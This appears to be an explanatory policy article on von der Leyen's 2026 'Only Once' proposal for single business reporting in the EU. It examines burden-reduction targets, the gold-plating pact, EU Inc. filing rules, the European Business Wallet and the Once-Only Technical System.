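# Von der Leyen's "Only Once" proposal to use AI so that EU businesses report data a single time

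## What von der Leyen proposed in October 2026

In October 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, announced a proposal called "Only Once". Companies in the European Union (EU) would report each piece of data to public authorities a single time, and artificial intelligence (AI) would help the administration use it. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (ministers from the 27 member states) then amend and adopt. Von der Leyen's announcement was one sentence in a speech, and an announcement by the Commission's president can at most start that process.

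The proposal responds to an old complaint that EU companies must give overlapping information to many public bodies. A company deals with a tax office, a social security fund, a statistics office and a business register, which is the official national record of companies and their basic details. Depending on its trade, it may also answer to environmental, financial or product-safety regulators. In 2024, reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta made the cost of such requirements a higher priority for the EU. The Commission has since made "simplification" a flagship policy of von der Leyen's second term. It mainly uses omnibuses, which are proposals that each amend several EU laws at once.

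### One sentence in Taormina

Von der Leyen spoke on Monday 12 October 2026 in Taormina, Sicily, at a closed-door meeting of her centre-right political group, the European People's Party. The speech is known publicly through press reports. *Ursula Von der Leyen wants AI to cut how often EU businesses* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by the technology news site The Next Web, relays an account by Politico, which cited a copy of the text. Von der Leyen complained that firms lose time giving the same details to one authority after another, at a cost that neither they nor Europe can bear. As a remedy, she said, "we will introduce 'Only Once', to report data only once". She added that AI would help "the administration" to make "efficient use" of what companies had sent.

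According to Stanciuc, von der Leyen had never before openly proposed using AI to reduce companies' paperwork. The Commission had already included single reporting, without mentioning AI, in its March 2026 proposal for EU Inc., a company form that would be valid in every member state.

She did not explain how the AI would work, which companies the rule would cover or when the Commission would introduce it. Her wording is also ambiguous. "The administration" could mean the Commission and the EU's agencies, national authorities, or all of them. A rule for the EU's own bodies would be by far the easiest to introduce, but it would not change most filings, because companies send most of their reports, including many required by EU law, to national offices. "Data" could mean only a company's name, address and directors, or it could also include payroll, tax and emissions.

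The legal form is also undecided. A tax office normally asks for a figure because a law requires it to, and it cannot stop asking just because another office has the answer. The Commission could propose changing those laws one at a time, propose a general rule that lets a company decline to resend what an authority already holds, or only issue a non-binding recommendation.

The Next Web's summary interpreted von der Leyen as saying that AI would help authorities share the data, but her phrase, "efficient use", is broader. It could cover software that finds a company's earlier answer and passes it to the next authority, which would spare the company a filing. It could also cover software that analyses reports after they arrive. That might make inspectors more productive without reducing the number of forms a company fills in, so it would not address the complaint she started from.

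### Reporting obligations and the once-only principle

A reporting obligation is a legal duty to send information to an authority. Some reports are due regularly, such as annual accounts or VAT returns, while others are due after an event, such as a workplace accident or a cyberattack. Each obligation has its own legal basis, which sets who must report, what, how often and to whom. Different departments wrote these laws in different decades for their own purposes, and nobody planned the obligations as a whole.

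Under the once-only principle, people and firms give a piece of information to the state once, and authorities then share it among themselves. EU governments have endorsed the principle for years, notably in the 2017 Tallinn Declaration on digital government. The *Aide Memoire for March 2026 European Council Conclusions* (2026), a short list of principles and deadlines for the single market, also includes it, alongside "digital by default" and "think small first". Von der Leyen's "Only Once" proposal adopts the principle and adds AI.

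Applying the principle to even one piece of data takes several steps. Suppose a labour inspectorate needs a company's address, which the business register already holds. The inspectorate has to know that the register has it and needs a legal right to obtain it. Both bodies have to recognise the company as the same one, which is much easier with a common identification number than with a name. The address also has to be recent enough for the inspectorate's purpose. If it is wrong, somebody has to correct it, and the law has to specify who bears the consequences if a letter went to the old premises.

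Unlike addresses, some items look alike but are defined differently in different laws, so sharing them does not help. One law may require a company's headcount on 31 December. Another may require the yearly average in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time workers count as one, and a third may exclude apprentices. The company then sends three correct numbers, none of which can replace another.

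Governments can either agree on one definition or collect the underlying detail, such as each contract with its hours and dates, and calculate all three numbers from that. Agreeing on a definition is a political matter as well as a technical one, because thresholds in labour, tax and accounting law often depend on the size of the workforce, so a new way of counting changes which companies fall under the rules. Collecting the detail lets a company report once, but it has to hand over far more data than any single form used to require. AI may be able to detect that two fields are related, but it cannot derive hours worked from a head count alone.

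"Report data only once" describes two different reforms. When the reported items are identical, the work is mostly connecting data systems and getting legal permission to share the data. Items that are only similar require someone to rewrite definitions or collect more detailed data, and von der Leyen did not say whether her proposal includes this.

### The burden targets and how the Commission counts savings

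"Only Once" would presumably count towards the Commission's target, set at the start of its term, of cutting the administrative burden by 25% for all companies and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff, by 2029. Von der Leyen (2026) restated this target in Paris on 27 August 2026, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*, given to the French employers' federation MEDEF. Administrative burden means the time and money that firms spend on reporting and similar paperwork. The Commission puts the 25% cut at EUR 37.5 billion a year, a quarter of the EUR 150 billion in recurring administrative costs that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, estimated for 2022.

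No company keeps an account called "paperwork", so officials have to estimate. The usual method is the Standard Cost Model, which the Netherlands pioneered. In its basic form it is a multiplication:

annual cost = number of firms × reports per year × hours per report × hourly labour cost

In a hypothetical case, 100,000 firms complete a form twice a year, at three hours a time and EUR 40 an hour, which costs them EUR 24 million a year. If half an hour of the three goes into retyping details that another authority already has, a once-only rule that worked perfectly would save EUR 4 million. The other EUR 20 million would remain, because it pays for working out figures that only this form requires. How much "Only Once" could contribute to the target therefore depends heavily on how much of companies' reporting time is repetition. Nobody can calculate that contribution without knowing which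 firms, forms and data the proposal would cover.

The method has known weaknesses. The hour estimates often come from expert judgement or interviews with a modest number of firms, and multiplying them by hundreds of thousands of companies turns a small error into a large one. The model also assumes that every firm complies fully. The Commission's target covers only recurring costs, so it excludes one-off costs, which could be considerable for a once-only system because both companies and authorities would have to change their software.

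Three savings figures circulated in the second half of 2026, and they are easy to confuse. Von der Leyen gave the first two in Paris. The third comes from the European Commission's annual plan, *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), dated 4 November.

| Annual saving | Date of statement | What the figure covers | Share of the EUR 37.5 billion target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 6 billion | August 2026 | The six omnibuses with political agreement | 16% |
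| EUR 17 billion | August 2026 | All 12 omnibuses, including those still under negotiation | 45% |
| EUR 22.3 billion | November 2026 | The 12 omnibuses and other simplification measures, once fully implemented | 59% |

The highest figure is the least certain. It is the amount the proposals "could save", according to the work programme, and it assumes that Parliament and Council adopt them without weakening them. By August the two institutions had agreed on half of the packages, which account for only about a third of the savings. The difference between EUR 17 billion and EUR 22.3 billion probably reflects the wider list of measures more than any progress between the two figures. None of these sums includes a published estimate for "Only Once".

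El Español's *Von der Leyen propone un gran pacto contra la sobreregulación* (2026) presented the EUR 22.3 billion in its headline as the annual saving from the pact against gold-plating that von der Leyen launched on the day of the Taormina speech. In the work programme, however, the figure refers to the simplification proposals that the Commission has already made, and the pact is mentioned separately with no estimate of savings.

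### The pact against gold-plating

Much EU law takes the form of directives, which set a result and let each country write its own law to achieve it. Gold-plating means adding national requirements at that stage. Euronews (2026) noted in February that European companies have long complained that gold-plating raises their costs. It also makes single reporting harder. If a directive asks for ten items and three governments each add a few of their own, a company that operates in all three countries faces three different forms, and one submission no longer satisfies all three governments.

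Some additions are deliberate. Many directives set minimum standards and expressly allow stricter national rules, for instance to protect workers or the environment, so a government may have added a requirement because its voters or parliament wanted it.

Von der Leyen set out her answer in a letter to the 27 national leaders on 12 October, before their summit later that week, as La Provincia Unica Tv's *Von der Leyen ai 27* (2026) reported from the news agency ANSA. In the Taormina speech, she also urged governments to sign the pact. The pact starts from the principle that an EU rule should not become more complicated when governments write it into national law. According to Stanciuc, a government that signed would have to disclose the requirements it adds to EU law, justify them and assess their effect on businesses.

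In its work programme, the European Commission goes a little further. It says governments should also disclose effects on the single market, and it describes a "review and remove" mechanism within the European Semester, the yearly cycle in which the Commission examines national economic and budget policies. The Semester works mostly through recommendations, which governments often don't implement. Under the pact, a ministry could probably keep its extra data fields if it was willing to explain them in public.

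Governments do not appear to have signed the pact against gold-plating. In February 2026, von der Leyen wrote to EU leaders that the Commission would launch an initiative against the practice. On 16 September, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a leaflet of quotes and plans, listed the pact by name among the initiatives for her annual address. On 12 October, Ressese (2026), in *Von der Leyen lancia il Patto contro il gold-plating*, reported for the Italian news site Eunews that the pact would be signed by the end of the year. Three weeks later, the Commission was promising only to "work towards" the pact, and no signature had been reported by early December.

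### What followed by December 2026

The pact has a text of sorts, a rough deadline and a place in the Commission's plans. There is much less on record about "Only Once", and no draft law under that name had surfaced by early December 2026.

"Only Once" was also missing from the Commission's plans just before the speech. Each September the President sends the heads of the Parliament and the Council presidency a letter of intent with the main proposals for the year ahead. The 2026 letter, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), has the same title as the leaflet. It lists new competitiveness initiatives, from faster permits to a simplification package for transport, but neither "Only Once" nor any other single-reporting scheme is among them. The letter contains general promises to cut burdens and to design new proposals for simplicity from the start.

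The EU's heads of state and government met in the European Council three days after Taormina and adopted conclusions on competitiveness on 15 October (European Council, 2026). They asked the Commission for more initiatives to cut reporting obligations, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, and to avoid gold-plating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for faster reforms amid energy crisis and Ukraine war* (2026). That article does not mention "Only Once". The leaders' request also differs slightly from the proposal, since governments can abolish reports or share data, and can do either one without the other.

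Von der Leyen had an obvious occasion to return to the subject in early November, when she spoke to company founders in Brussels about the "maze" of rules they face when they expand abroad. She promoted EU Inc. as the remedy, according to The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen touts plans to make EU more business-friendly* (2026).

The work programme came out the next day. It is better evidence than the September letter of whether the Commission planned to act on the proposal, because it postdates the Taormina speech. In the competitiveness chapter, which covers administrative burdens, the Commission promises the pact, quicker permits and further simplification in transport, housing and digital policy, but does not mention "Only Once". The chapter also includes plans for AI in health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, but not in public administration. A single-reporting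 rule could still become part of the digital simplification work, though the Commission did not link the two.

On 3 December, ministers for the internal market and industry returned to the wider agenda, debating "better regulation" principles and the One Europe, One Market roadmap, a programme of single-market measures that the EU institutions want to finish by the end of 2027. The summary in the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) also lists debates on industrial policy and public procurement, but no item on single reporting.

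That agenda does contain one dated commitment with nearly the same name. The *Aide Memoire for March 2026 European Council Conclusions* lists "Once only through European business wallet" for the end of 2026, next to EU Inc. The wallet is a planned digital tool that companies would use to store official documents and present them to authorities. From this, "Only Once" looks more like a new label for work already under way, with AI added, than a separate law in preparation. However, "we will introduce" suggests something new, and three weeks is a short time for a new idea to get from a party meeting into the Commission's annual plan.

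### Reactions

Few people have responded to "Only Once" itself. The clearest criticism came from the Czech technology site SMARTmania two days after the speech. In *Evropa chce zkrotit byrokracii pomocí AI*, Homola (2026) observed that Europe wants to tame bureaucracy with AI but so far has mainly a slogan, with no details and no date. The Commission has not published either since then.

Most other comment from these months is about simplification in general or the pact. It shows the political conditions a single-reporting rule would face, but it is neither support for von der Leyen's proposal nor opposition to it.

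Small businesses want less paperwork but doubt that the Commission's programme is built around their needs. SMEunited, the European association of small and medium-sized firms, went to a summit of EU leaders, employers and trade unions on 14 October calling for lighter burdens and a bold growth strategy, as set out in EUbusiness' *Less burden, better investment* (2026). By 4 November it had become more critical. The Commission had withdrawn a proposed regulation against late payment in its work programme, and SMEunited's statement, EUbusiness' *Commission Work Programme 2027* (2026), said the resulting simplification agenda does not deliver for small firms. Waiting months for a customer to pay may well harm a small supplier more than filling in a duplicate form. SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, said that more than half of all companies in 17 member states report payment problems.

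In October 2025 the leaders of 19 countries urged the EU to "review, reduce and restrain" its legislation, according to Reuters' *Merz, Macron, Meloni urge new EU drive to cut red tape* (2025). In September 2026 Austria led a group of 13 that called for a year of implementation and consolidation, with a "deep cleaning" of existing law and a systematic check of how new rules would affect businesses, according to Euronews' *13 EU countries call for 'deep cleaning' of European laws* (2026).

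Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy and simplification, complained in an interview that subject specialists in these governments were obstructing the effort (Euractiv, *Brüssel drängt auf einen Ansatz „von oben nach unten“*, 2026). He wanted national leaders to steer it so that their own officials could not undermine it. If he is right, "Only Once" would face resistance from the same officials. A head of government can promise that companies will report once, but the official who runs a survey or register then has to give up a form and rely on data that another office collected for another purpose, and may have good reasons to refuse.

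*Gold-plating* (2026), by the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre (EPC), argues that von der Leyen's pact does not go far enough.

Environmental campaigners object to the whole direction. In February 2026, before an informal summit on competitiveness, Greenpeace wrote to von der Leyen and António Costa, the President of the European Council, about a discussion paper by the German and Italian governments. In the letter, *Don’t allow the EU to become President Trump's El Dorado* (2026), Greenpeace warned that the paper's measures would dismantle democratic checks and balances and let US interests and corporations profit at the expense of Europe's security. Greenpeace was objecting to the removal of safeguards, eight months before the Taormina speech. A rule that only stopped authorities from asking for the same item twice would leave those safeguards in place and might give inspectors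 better data. The objection would be stronger if governments harmonised their forms by deleting whatever did not match, since they would delete some items that regulators had been using.

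## Filing company details once under EU Inc. and the business wallet

The closest thing to "Only Once" in draft law is EU Inc., an optional company form that the Commission proposed on 18 March 2026, seven months before von der Leyen's speech. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026, COM(2026) 321) would let founders in any member state choose a limited liability company with the same core rules everywhere. According to the Commission, founders now face 27 legal systems and more than 60 company forms, and setting up a company can take weeks or months. Officials call the scheme the "28th regime" because it would exist alongside the 27 national ones.

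An EU Inc. company would still be listed in its home country's business register, and that country's law would apply where the EU text leaves something open. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly, over a directive, partly to prevent member states from adding their own requirements, known as gold-plating. Most of the proposal's more than 100 articles deal with shares, directors, financing and closure. The few on filing specify which data each office must pass on and to which office.

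### The link between business registers

Each EU country keeps its own company register. The EU has no register of its own, but the Business Registers Interconnection System (BRIS) connects the national ones. Anyone can use it to look up a company from another member state on the EU's e-Justice website, where the field labels appear in every official language. The registers also use it to send each other data. Each company has a European Unique Identifier (EUID), so a register in Spain can find a Portuguese company's record without comparing names and addresses.

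Directive (EU) 2025/25 on digital company law requires the registers to do more through BRIS. When a company opens a branch or subsidiary in another member state, the register there must get the company's details from the home register instead of asking the company for them again. The directive also introduces an EU Company Certificate, which proves a company's basic details in any EU language, and a standard digital power of attorney. It drops the apostille, an official stamp that authorities abroad often demand on company documents. Governments have until July 2027 to write these rules into national law.

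When the Commission proposed the directive in 2023, it estimated that the rules would save cross-border businesses EUR 437 million a year, according to ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. The rules would apply to about 16 million limited liability companies and two million partnerships. The average saving would be about EUR 24 a year each, but the savings would go to the minority that expand abroad. The estimate covers the whole package, including the end of apostilles and certified translations, so it does not show how much comes from filing once.

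The directive's once-only rule for branches and subsidiaries applies to data shared between business registers, so a founder may still have to give the same details separately to one country's tax office, social security fund and anti-money-laundering register. EU Inc. would include those offices in the data sharing.

### One founder's data, step by step

A founder who wants to set up a software company in Portugal and be its director would go to the "EU central interface", a website that the Commission would run as part of BRIS, identify herself electronically and fill in one form. The form would combine the questions from the business register, the offices that issue tax identification and VAT numbers, and the beneficial ownership register, which lists the people who ultimately own or control a company. Much of the saving would come from this merged form. Each answer would go into a labelled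 field that software can read, so nobody would have to retype it or work out what it means.

She attaches the articles of association, which set the company's internal rules. If she uses the standard EU template, they come in Portuguese and in a language customary in international business, in practice English. The system checks her proposed company name against registered trade marks and existing company names.

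The interface then sends everything to the Portuguese business register and keeps no permanent copy at EU level. Before registration, an official, judge or notary must check the application, depending on the country. This "preventive control" covers the form and minimum content of the articles, the company's name and purpose, and the applicant's legal capacity and authority to act for the company. With the EU template, the check and registration together may take no more than 48 hours and cost no more than EUR 100. With custom articles, the limit is five working days and the EUR 100 cap does not apply. The founder can follow the application online, but the Portuguese authorities still decide whether to register the company.

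Once a company is registered, the register must immediately send its details and EUID to the two tax-number offices, the beneficial ownership register and the social security authorities. The company gets both tax numbers without applying separately, but the office that issues VAT numbers may ask for more information if it is strictly necessary and cannot be found elsewhere. Tax authorities have reason to want this exception because fraudsters set up new companies to claim VAT refunds.

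Suppose the company moves a year later. The founder reports the new address to the business register, directly or through the interface, and the register passes it to every office that received the old one. Otherwise, the offices would soon hold different addresses and would have to ask the company again. Changes to the articles have a five-day deadline, and the system automatically produces the updated full text if the company used the template.

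The automatic transfer works only within Portugal unless the company registers a branch abroad. If it opens one in Spain, the Spanish register retrieves the company's details through BRIS and sends them, along with the branch's details, to the Spanish tax and social security offices. When the company closes, the business register again forwards the information it has received to offices that each government selects.

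The Commission planned a central EU register for a second stage. It would develop the interface "towards" such a register, and would have to adopt technical specifications within 18 months of the regulation starting to apply. The regulation would apply a year after entering into force, so the specifications might come two and a half years after adoption, and the register later still. The proposal does not settle whether the central register would replace the national records or only provide a common way to access them.

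### The rule for all other authorities

The transfers above go to a fixed list of offices. Article 28 of the proposal sets a general once-only rule for all other authorities, from labour inspectorates to courts. They may not ask an EU Inc. company for information that is publicly available through BRIS and in the business register, and must look it up there instead.

This is close to what von der Leyen promised in October, but there are two exceptions. Authorities may ask anyway, case by case, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or abuse. The second, much wider exception keeps in force existing duties in EU or national law to submit documents "to complete procedural requirements". The European Commission gives tax declarations and bids for public contracts as examples. Most authorities that ask for a company's details do so under some legal procedure, so a ministry that wanted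 to keep its form could probably argue that this exception covers it. Courts would have to decide how broadly the exception applies.

### The European Business Wallet

The Commission proposed the European Business Wallet on 19 November 2025, together with a package of simpler digital rules, to give companies a tool for reducing repeated paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), companies could use it to sign, timestamp and seal documents, store and exchange verified ones, and communicate securely with authorities and other businesses across the EU. An EU Inc. company might keep its EU Company Certificate there, along with register extracts and the power of attorney for an accountant who files on its behalf.

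An authority would check such a document by its electronic seal. The register that issues the document uses a secret key to compute the seal from its contents, and the authority's software verifies the seal with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the document, the check fails. An authority that still has reasonable doubts about a document from another member state can ask the register that issued it, either directly or through the register in its own country. The EUID links the wallet to the company's entry in the business register.

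A valid seal proves where a document came from and that nobody has changed it, but not that its contents are still true. A certificate issued in March may name a director who left in May, so the proposal treats it as evidence of the company's details at the time of issue. An authority that needs current details has to check the register.

The wallet therefore differs from the once-only principle. It lets a company send its certificate faster, but the company still has to send it to each authority that asks. Under EU Inc., the authorities would get the data from each other, and the company would send nothing. The March 2026 list of single-market deadlines treats the wallet and the once-only principle as the same thing.

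Buying a business wallet would be optional for an EU Inc. company. A company can buy one only after it exists, so our founder would make her first filing with her personal electronic identity. Afterwards the company could use a wallet to sign its filings, including the form for a new branch or subsidiary.

The Commission expects the wallets to save businesses EUR 150 billion a year, which equals Eurostat's estimate of all recurring administrative costs. The two figures can't measure the same thing unless the wallets would eliminate all of those costs. The savings estimate presumably includes dealings between companies, and it should not be added to the Commission's progress towards its burden target.

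The wallet is not yet law. The Council has adopted its position and aims to reach a political agreement with Parliament by the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *European Council adopts position on business wallet proposal*.

### Council and Parliament on EU Inc.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on EU Inc. on 23 October 2026, eleven days after the Taormina speech (Council of the EU press release, *EU Inc*, 2026). The Council kept online registration within two days for at most EUR 100. It deleted the central digital register and the chapter on insolvency, and limited the tax rules for employee stock options to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to EUR 150 million (EconoTimes, *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc*, 2026).

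Without the central register, the founder would still file once, using one form to send data to the Portuguese register, which would pass it to the Portuguese tax and social security offices. The Council is not reported to have removed these transfers or the general rule in Article 28, although ministers could still narrow either in negotiations. Deleting the central register has a bigger effect on consistency, because 27 registers would keep running their own systems and could handle the same form differently.

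Unlike the Council, Parliament has not agreed on a position. In a resolution of 20 January 2026, before the Commission's proposal, it asked for a new company form with simplified formation and registration. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *28th regime corporate legal framework* (2026), describes the once-only filing rules without supporting or opposing them. The dispute in Parliament is about workers' rights and had stalled the proposal by late October, according to Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026).

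Parliament's calendar gave 12 November as an indicative date for a plenary vote on EU Inc., but EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), the parliamentary research service's summary of the first November session, does not list one. Negotiations with the Council can start only after Parliament has a position, so the Commission's goal of an agreement by the end of 2026 looks very hard to meet.

### Objections from notaries, unions and founders

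During the Commission's consultations, notaries and a few governments insisted on checks before a company is formed. Notaries have a commercial interest in such checks, because founders in several countries have to pay a notary. But the concern also applies to filing once. If a false address or a front man gets past the business register, the error now reaches the tax office, the social security authorities and the ownership register within moments, and none of them asks the company a question that might expose it.

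The Commission kept the checks and lets each country keep its notaries. It argues that reliable checks allow other authorities to trust the data, and that fraud becomes harder when they all work from the same record. Both arguments depend on how thorough a check can be in 48 hours. The proposal does not require the other authorities to check the data again, but they keep their power to investigate fraud.

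The European Commission acknowledges that the EUR 100 cap would reduce the income of registers and notaries, and expects more business activity and tax revenue from new companies to make up for at least part of it. Notaries would not receive the tax revenue, so this would help them less than it would help governments. The Commission estimates one-off costs of EUR 2.7 million for all member states together to connect to the interface, and about EUR 50,000 for each country that still has to link its checking authorities to the register. It gives no figure for the transfers to tax and social security offices, and expects only "limited" costs because governments are already digitalising. That estimate is the most likely to be too low, because these transfers involve connecting the most offices.

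Trade unions fear that EU Inc. companies will register in countries where employees have no right to seats on the board. Some countries give employees of larger companies that right. An EU Inc. company would follow the rules of the country where it has its registered office, and founders could choose that country freely, even if they run the business from another. In the consultations, unions also asked the Commission to reform the European Company, an older EU-wide company form, before creating a new one.

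The Commission replies that national employment law continues to apply in full and that nobody may use EU Inc. to get around board participation rights. Unions say this pledge leaves loopholes, and members of Parliament cannot agree on how to close them, according to Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026). The Council would let governments decide whether to apply a mechanism for companies that reach a participation threshold in another member state. Esther Lynch, general secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation, called the Council's approach "a loophole factory for multinationals", as EconoTimes reported. The unions have a point, since a promise to respect the law of the registered office does little to answer the complaint that companies can choose where to register. A settlement would probably not need to change the filing rules, but those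 rules cannot take effect until the dispute is settled.

Start-up founders have the opposite complaint, that the scheme is becoming too weak. The EU–INC campaign, which had more than 26,000 supporters in late October according to its website, warns that without a central register the new company form could remain split among national systems. Supporters of the Council's version can answer that it keeps the quick, cheap registration. Irish Prime Minister Micheál Martin said that easier company formation and the ability to attract and keep staff would help start-ups and smaller firms grow.

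### Which data and firms the rules would cover

Under EU Inc., a company would submit its identifying details only once, but this would apply to little other information. The table shows how the Commission's text would treat different kinds of information.

| Information | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Name, address, directors, articles of association | File once with the business register, which passes the details on |
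| Data for tax and VAT numbers, beneficial owners | Enter in the same form at registration |
| Published annual accounts | File with the register, where other authorities would have to look them up |
| Tax and VAT returns | File separately, as now |
| Wages and contributions for each employee | Report separately, as now |
| Emissions, waste and other environmental reports | Report separately, as now |
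| Statistical surveys | Answer separately, except for facts already public in the register |

The accounts are the most interesting entry because they contain financial figures, not just names and addresses. A public body wanting last year's published turnover would have to look it up, unless an exception applied. The average number of employees could also become available through BRIS, where national law requires it in the accounts and software can extract it. But an authority that counts employees differently would still have to ask the company.

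The proposal achieves all this with almost no AI, which appears only in the rules on translation. Where an authority is entitled to a certified translation of a company document, a translation by an AI tool that the member state has approved would be enough, and the tool could be built into the wallet. The transfers run on common forms, labelled fields and the EUID, so software does not have to infer whether two entries from the same field mean the same thing. AI might be more useful for the reports in the lower half of the table, which governments have not put into a common form.

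Few firms would benefit at first, because the rules would apply only to companies that choose the new form. Existing companies could convert under national conversion rules, but only after two years on the register or two sets of approved annual accounts. The European Commission expects about 308,000 EU Inc. companies over ten years, equal to roughly 2% of the EU's 16 million limited liability companies. It estimates they would save EUR 328 million to EUR 440 million over that decade, or about EUR 1,100 to EUR 1,400 each. These savings come from simpler closure and other measures as well as from filing once. The yearly average is about 0.1% of the Commission's burden-reduction target.

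## The EU system for passing official documents between countries

EU Inc. and the business wallet are still drafts, but EU law has provided for a once-only system since 2018. Regulation (EU) 2018/1724 created the Single Digital Gateway, a common entry point to official information and online procedures in every member state. Article 14 required the Commission and the member states to build a system for authorities in different countries to exchange documents automatically. This part of the regulation applied from 12 December 2023, according to *The single digital gateway*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

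The Once-Only Technical System (OOTS) is the EU's largest attempt so far to put the once-only principle into practice. A student can use it to send a diploma to a foreign university, and a company can use it to prove to a foreign authority that it is registered at home. An authority has to offer a document through OOTS only if it already issues that document in an electronic format suited to automatic exchange.

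Documents stay in national systems rather than in a central OOTS store, and the Commission provides shared directories and technical standards, as Interoperable Europe's *Understanding the EU Once-Only Technical System (OOTS)* (2025) explains.

### The TOOP pilot

The Commission began testing the idea with company data in January 2017, in a research project called The Once-Only Principle Project (TOOP). Tallinn University of Technology coordinated it, and the Commission contributed EUR 8 million, according to Danube University Krems' *Once and for all*. The project was due to end in 2019, but *The Once Only Principle Project*, from the EU's research database CORDIS, covers work up to March 2021.

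TOOP had three pilots. One helped companies use public services abroad, one kept company data up to date across borders, and one put ship and crew certificates online. According to CORDIS, the partners hoped to connect 59 information systems in 21 countries. Their tests showed that authorities could exchange company data across borders without a central database, and OOTS uses the same basic design.

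Parliament and Council adopted the regulation in October 2018, less than two years into the project, without waiting for its results. OOTS fetches a document when somebody asks for it, but it does not notify the receiving authority when the company's details change later. The second pilot had explored such notifications, which might have been the function companies valued most.

### One company's request, step by step

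Suppose a Lithuanian building firm wants to work in Croatia and has to notify the authorities there. The European Commission's *About OOTS* lists two documents for this kind of notification: proof of business registration and proof of no criminal record. The firm's director starts on the Croatian authority's website.

She logs in with her Lithuanian electronic identity, which Croatia must accept if Lithuania has registered it under eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identification. The login stops strangers from requesting the firm's documents. Because it identifies her as a person, the website must also confirm that she may act for the company.

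Many companies could fail at this first step. For *Single market for services* (2026), the European Court of Auditors surveyed the national contact points where service companies are supposed to complete the formalities for working abroad. In 13 member states, companies could not use their national electronic identity at all of these contact points. The auditors did not examine OOTS itself, but a director must log in before using it.

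The website offers to fetch the registration extract, but the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that it may do so only if the director explicitly asks. She may upload the extract herself instead. Requiring her request prevents authorities from using OOTS to collect a firm's documents without its knowledge. Her request covers only this procedure, so she has to repeat it for the next authority.

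The Croatian website then searches two directories run by the Commission to find which Lithuanian document proves registration and who issues it. The Evidence Broker lists the documents each country can provide to prove that a given requirement is met. The Data Service Directory lists the authorities that supply those documents and the technical details for reaching them. parcifal.dev, a personal website, reproduces the official descriptions of both directories. In the procedure the Croatian government describes, the user also has to select the type of document, the country and the authority.

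This step protects against forgery, because the document comes from the office that issued it. But the directories contain only what governments have entered. If the Lithuanian register is missing from them, the director has to order the extract and upload it.

The request travels to Lithuania through eDelivery, a standard for secure messages between computer systems. The Lithuanian register compares the identity from the login with its own records and continues only if they match. Without this check, it could send another firm's documents.

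A match can fail because of a missing accent, a changed surname or an identification number that the login does not transmit. The European Unique Identifier, which business registers already use to recognise each other's companies, could make it easier to find the right registration extract. It would not help with the criminal record, because that office has to identify the director rather than the company. The European Commission's *Technical Design Documents* (2026) devote a chapter to the matching problem, but they are not binding.

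The director can now preview the extract and decide whether to send it. If it still names a former colleague as a director, she can stop the transfer, but she cannot correct the error in the preview because only the register can change its own entry.

The preview also makes the system hard to run unattended. A company's software could not send 50 documents overnight if a person had to look at each one first. Article 14 allows exchange without a preview where other EU or national law permits it.

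Once she agrees, the Lithuanian register sends the extract directly to the Croatian authority, which must treat it as authentic and may use it only for this notification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1463* requires a log of exchanges so that somebody can later trace a wrongful request.

The document may arrive as a PDF in Lithuanian. An official in Zagreb then has to translate it and type the address into the Croatian system, just as if the director had emailed it. The transfer saves the director some work but does little to reduce the administration's.

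### Countries, authorities and procedures connected

According to the European Commission, the system's common services went live in December 2023, and governments have been building their national platforms and connecting their authorities since then. The Portuguese government's *OOTS in production in the European Union* (2026) describes the system as operational in all 27 member states, which is true only in a narrow sense.

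According to the Portuguese page, 95 authorities had connected by the beginning of 2026, an average of three or four per country. The page also gives totals of 255 procedures and 377 types of document. These are presumably national versions of the items on much shorter EU lists, since the Commission cites 60 key documents and either 21 or 25 procedures, depending on the page. The Commission also advertises "+1,000 Public Authorities", but this appears to include many that are still connecting.

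Neither these numbers nor the six-level scale on which the Commission grades each country's technical progress shows how many documents have been exchanged. Austria's federal computing centre, BRZ, announced the country's top classification in October 2024 in *Highest classification for the Austrian SDGR-Once-Only* (2024). Croatia's Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation reported in *Croatia among top EU countries in OOTS implementation* that Croatia was one of only seven countries to have reached level five. Croatia has since reached level six, which means that services are "ready to be rolled out and used", according to the ministry's *OOTS platform*. A country can therefore get the highest grade before any company has used the system.

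Some services do work. The Netherlands and Germany have a live link, according to *European data exchange gets a kick-start with OOTS* by RINIS, the Dutch data exchange organisation. Finland launched one of the first services, for student funding, in 2025. Company documents were still being tested in November 2024, almost a year after the legal deadline. The European Commission's *The Once-Only hub* describes a three-day test event that month on business procedures and vehicle registers.

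The European Commission's staff document *Monitoring of EU-level recommendations 2025* (June 2026) describes cross-border data exchange and the once-only principle as "not yet fully operational in practice". It finds that the most complex procedures for businesses abroad are those involving permits, official certificates and proof documents, the documents OOTS is supposed to carry.

### The savings estimates

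The Commission says that OOTS saves businesses an average of EUR 5,247 per cross-border procedure and cuts the total time for small and medium-sized firms by 44%. Because so few authorities are connected, these averages probably come more from tests and modelling than from routine use. At EUR 40 an hour, EUR 5,247 would pay for about 130 hours of work. Uploading an extract takes far less time than that, so the figure presumably includes translations, certified copies and advisers, or covers procedures far more complicated than our builder's.

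A policy brief from Interoperable Europe (2025) projects benefits of around EUR 5 billion a year for businesses and citizens together. At the Commission's average saving, businesses would have to complete roughly 950,000 cross-border procedures a year through the system to produce that whole amount. The actual number would be lower because citizens would receive part of the benefit, but it would still be far more than 95 connected authorities are likely to handle.

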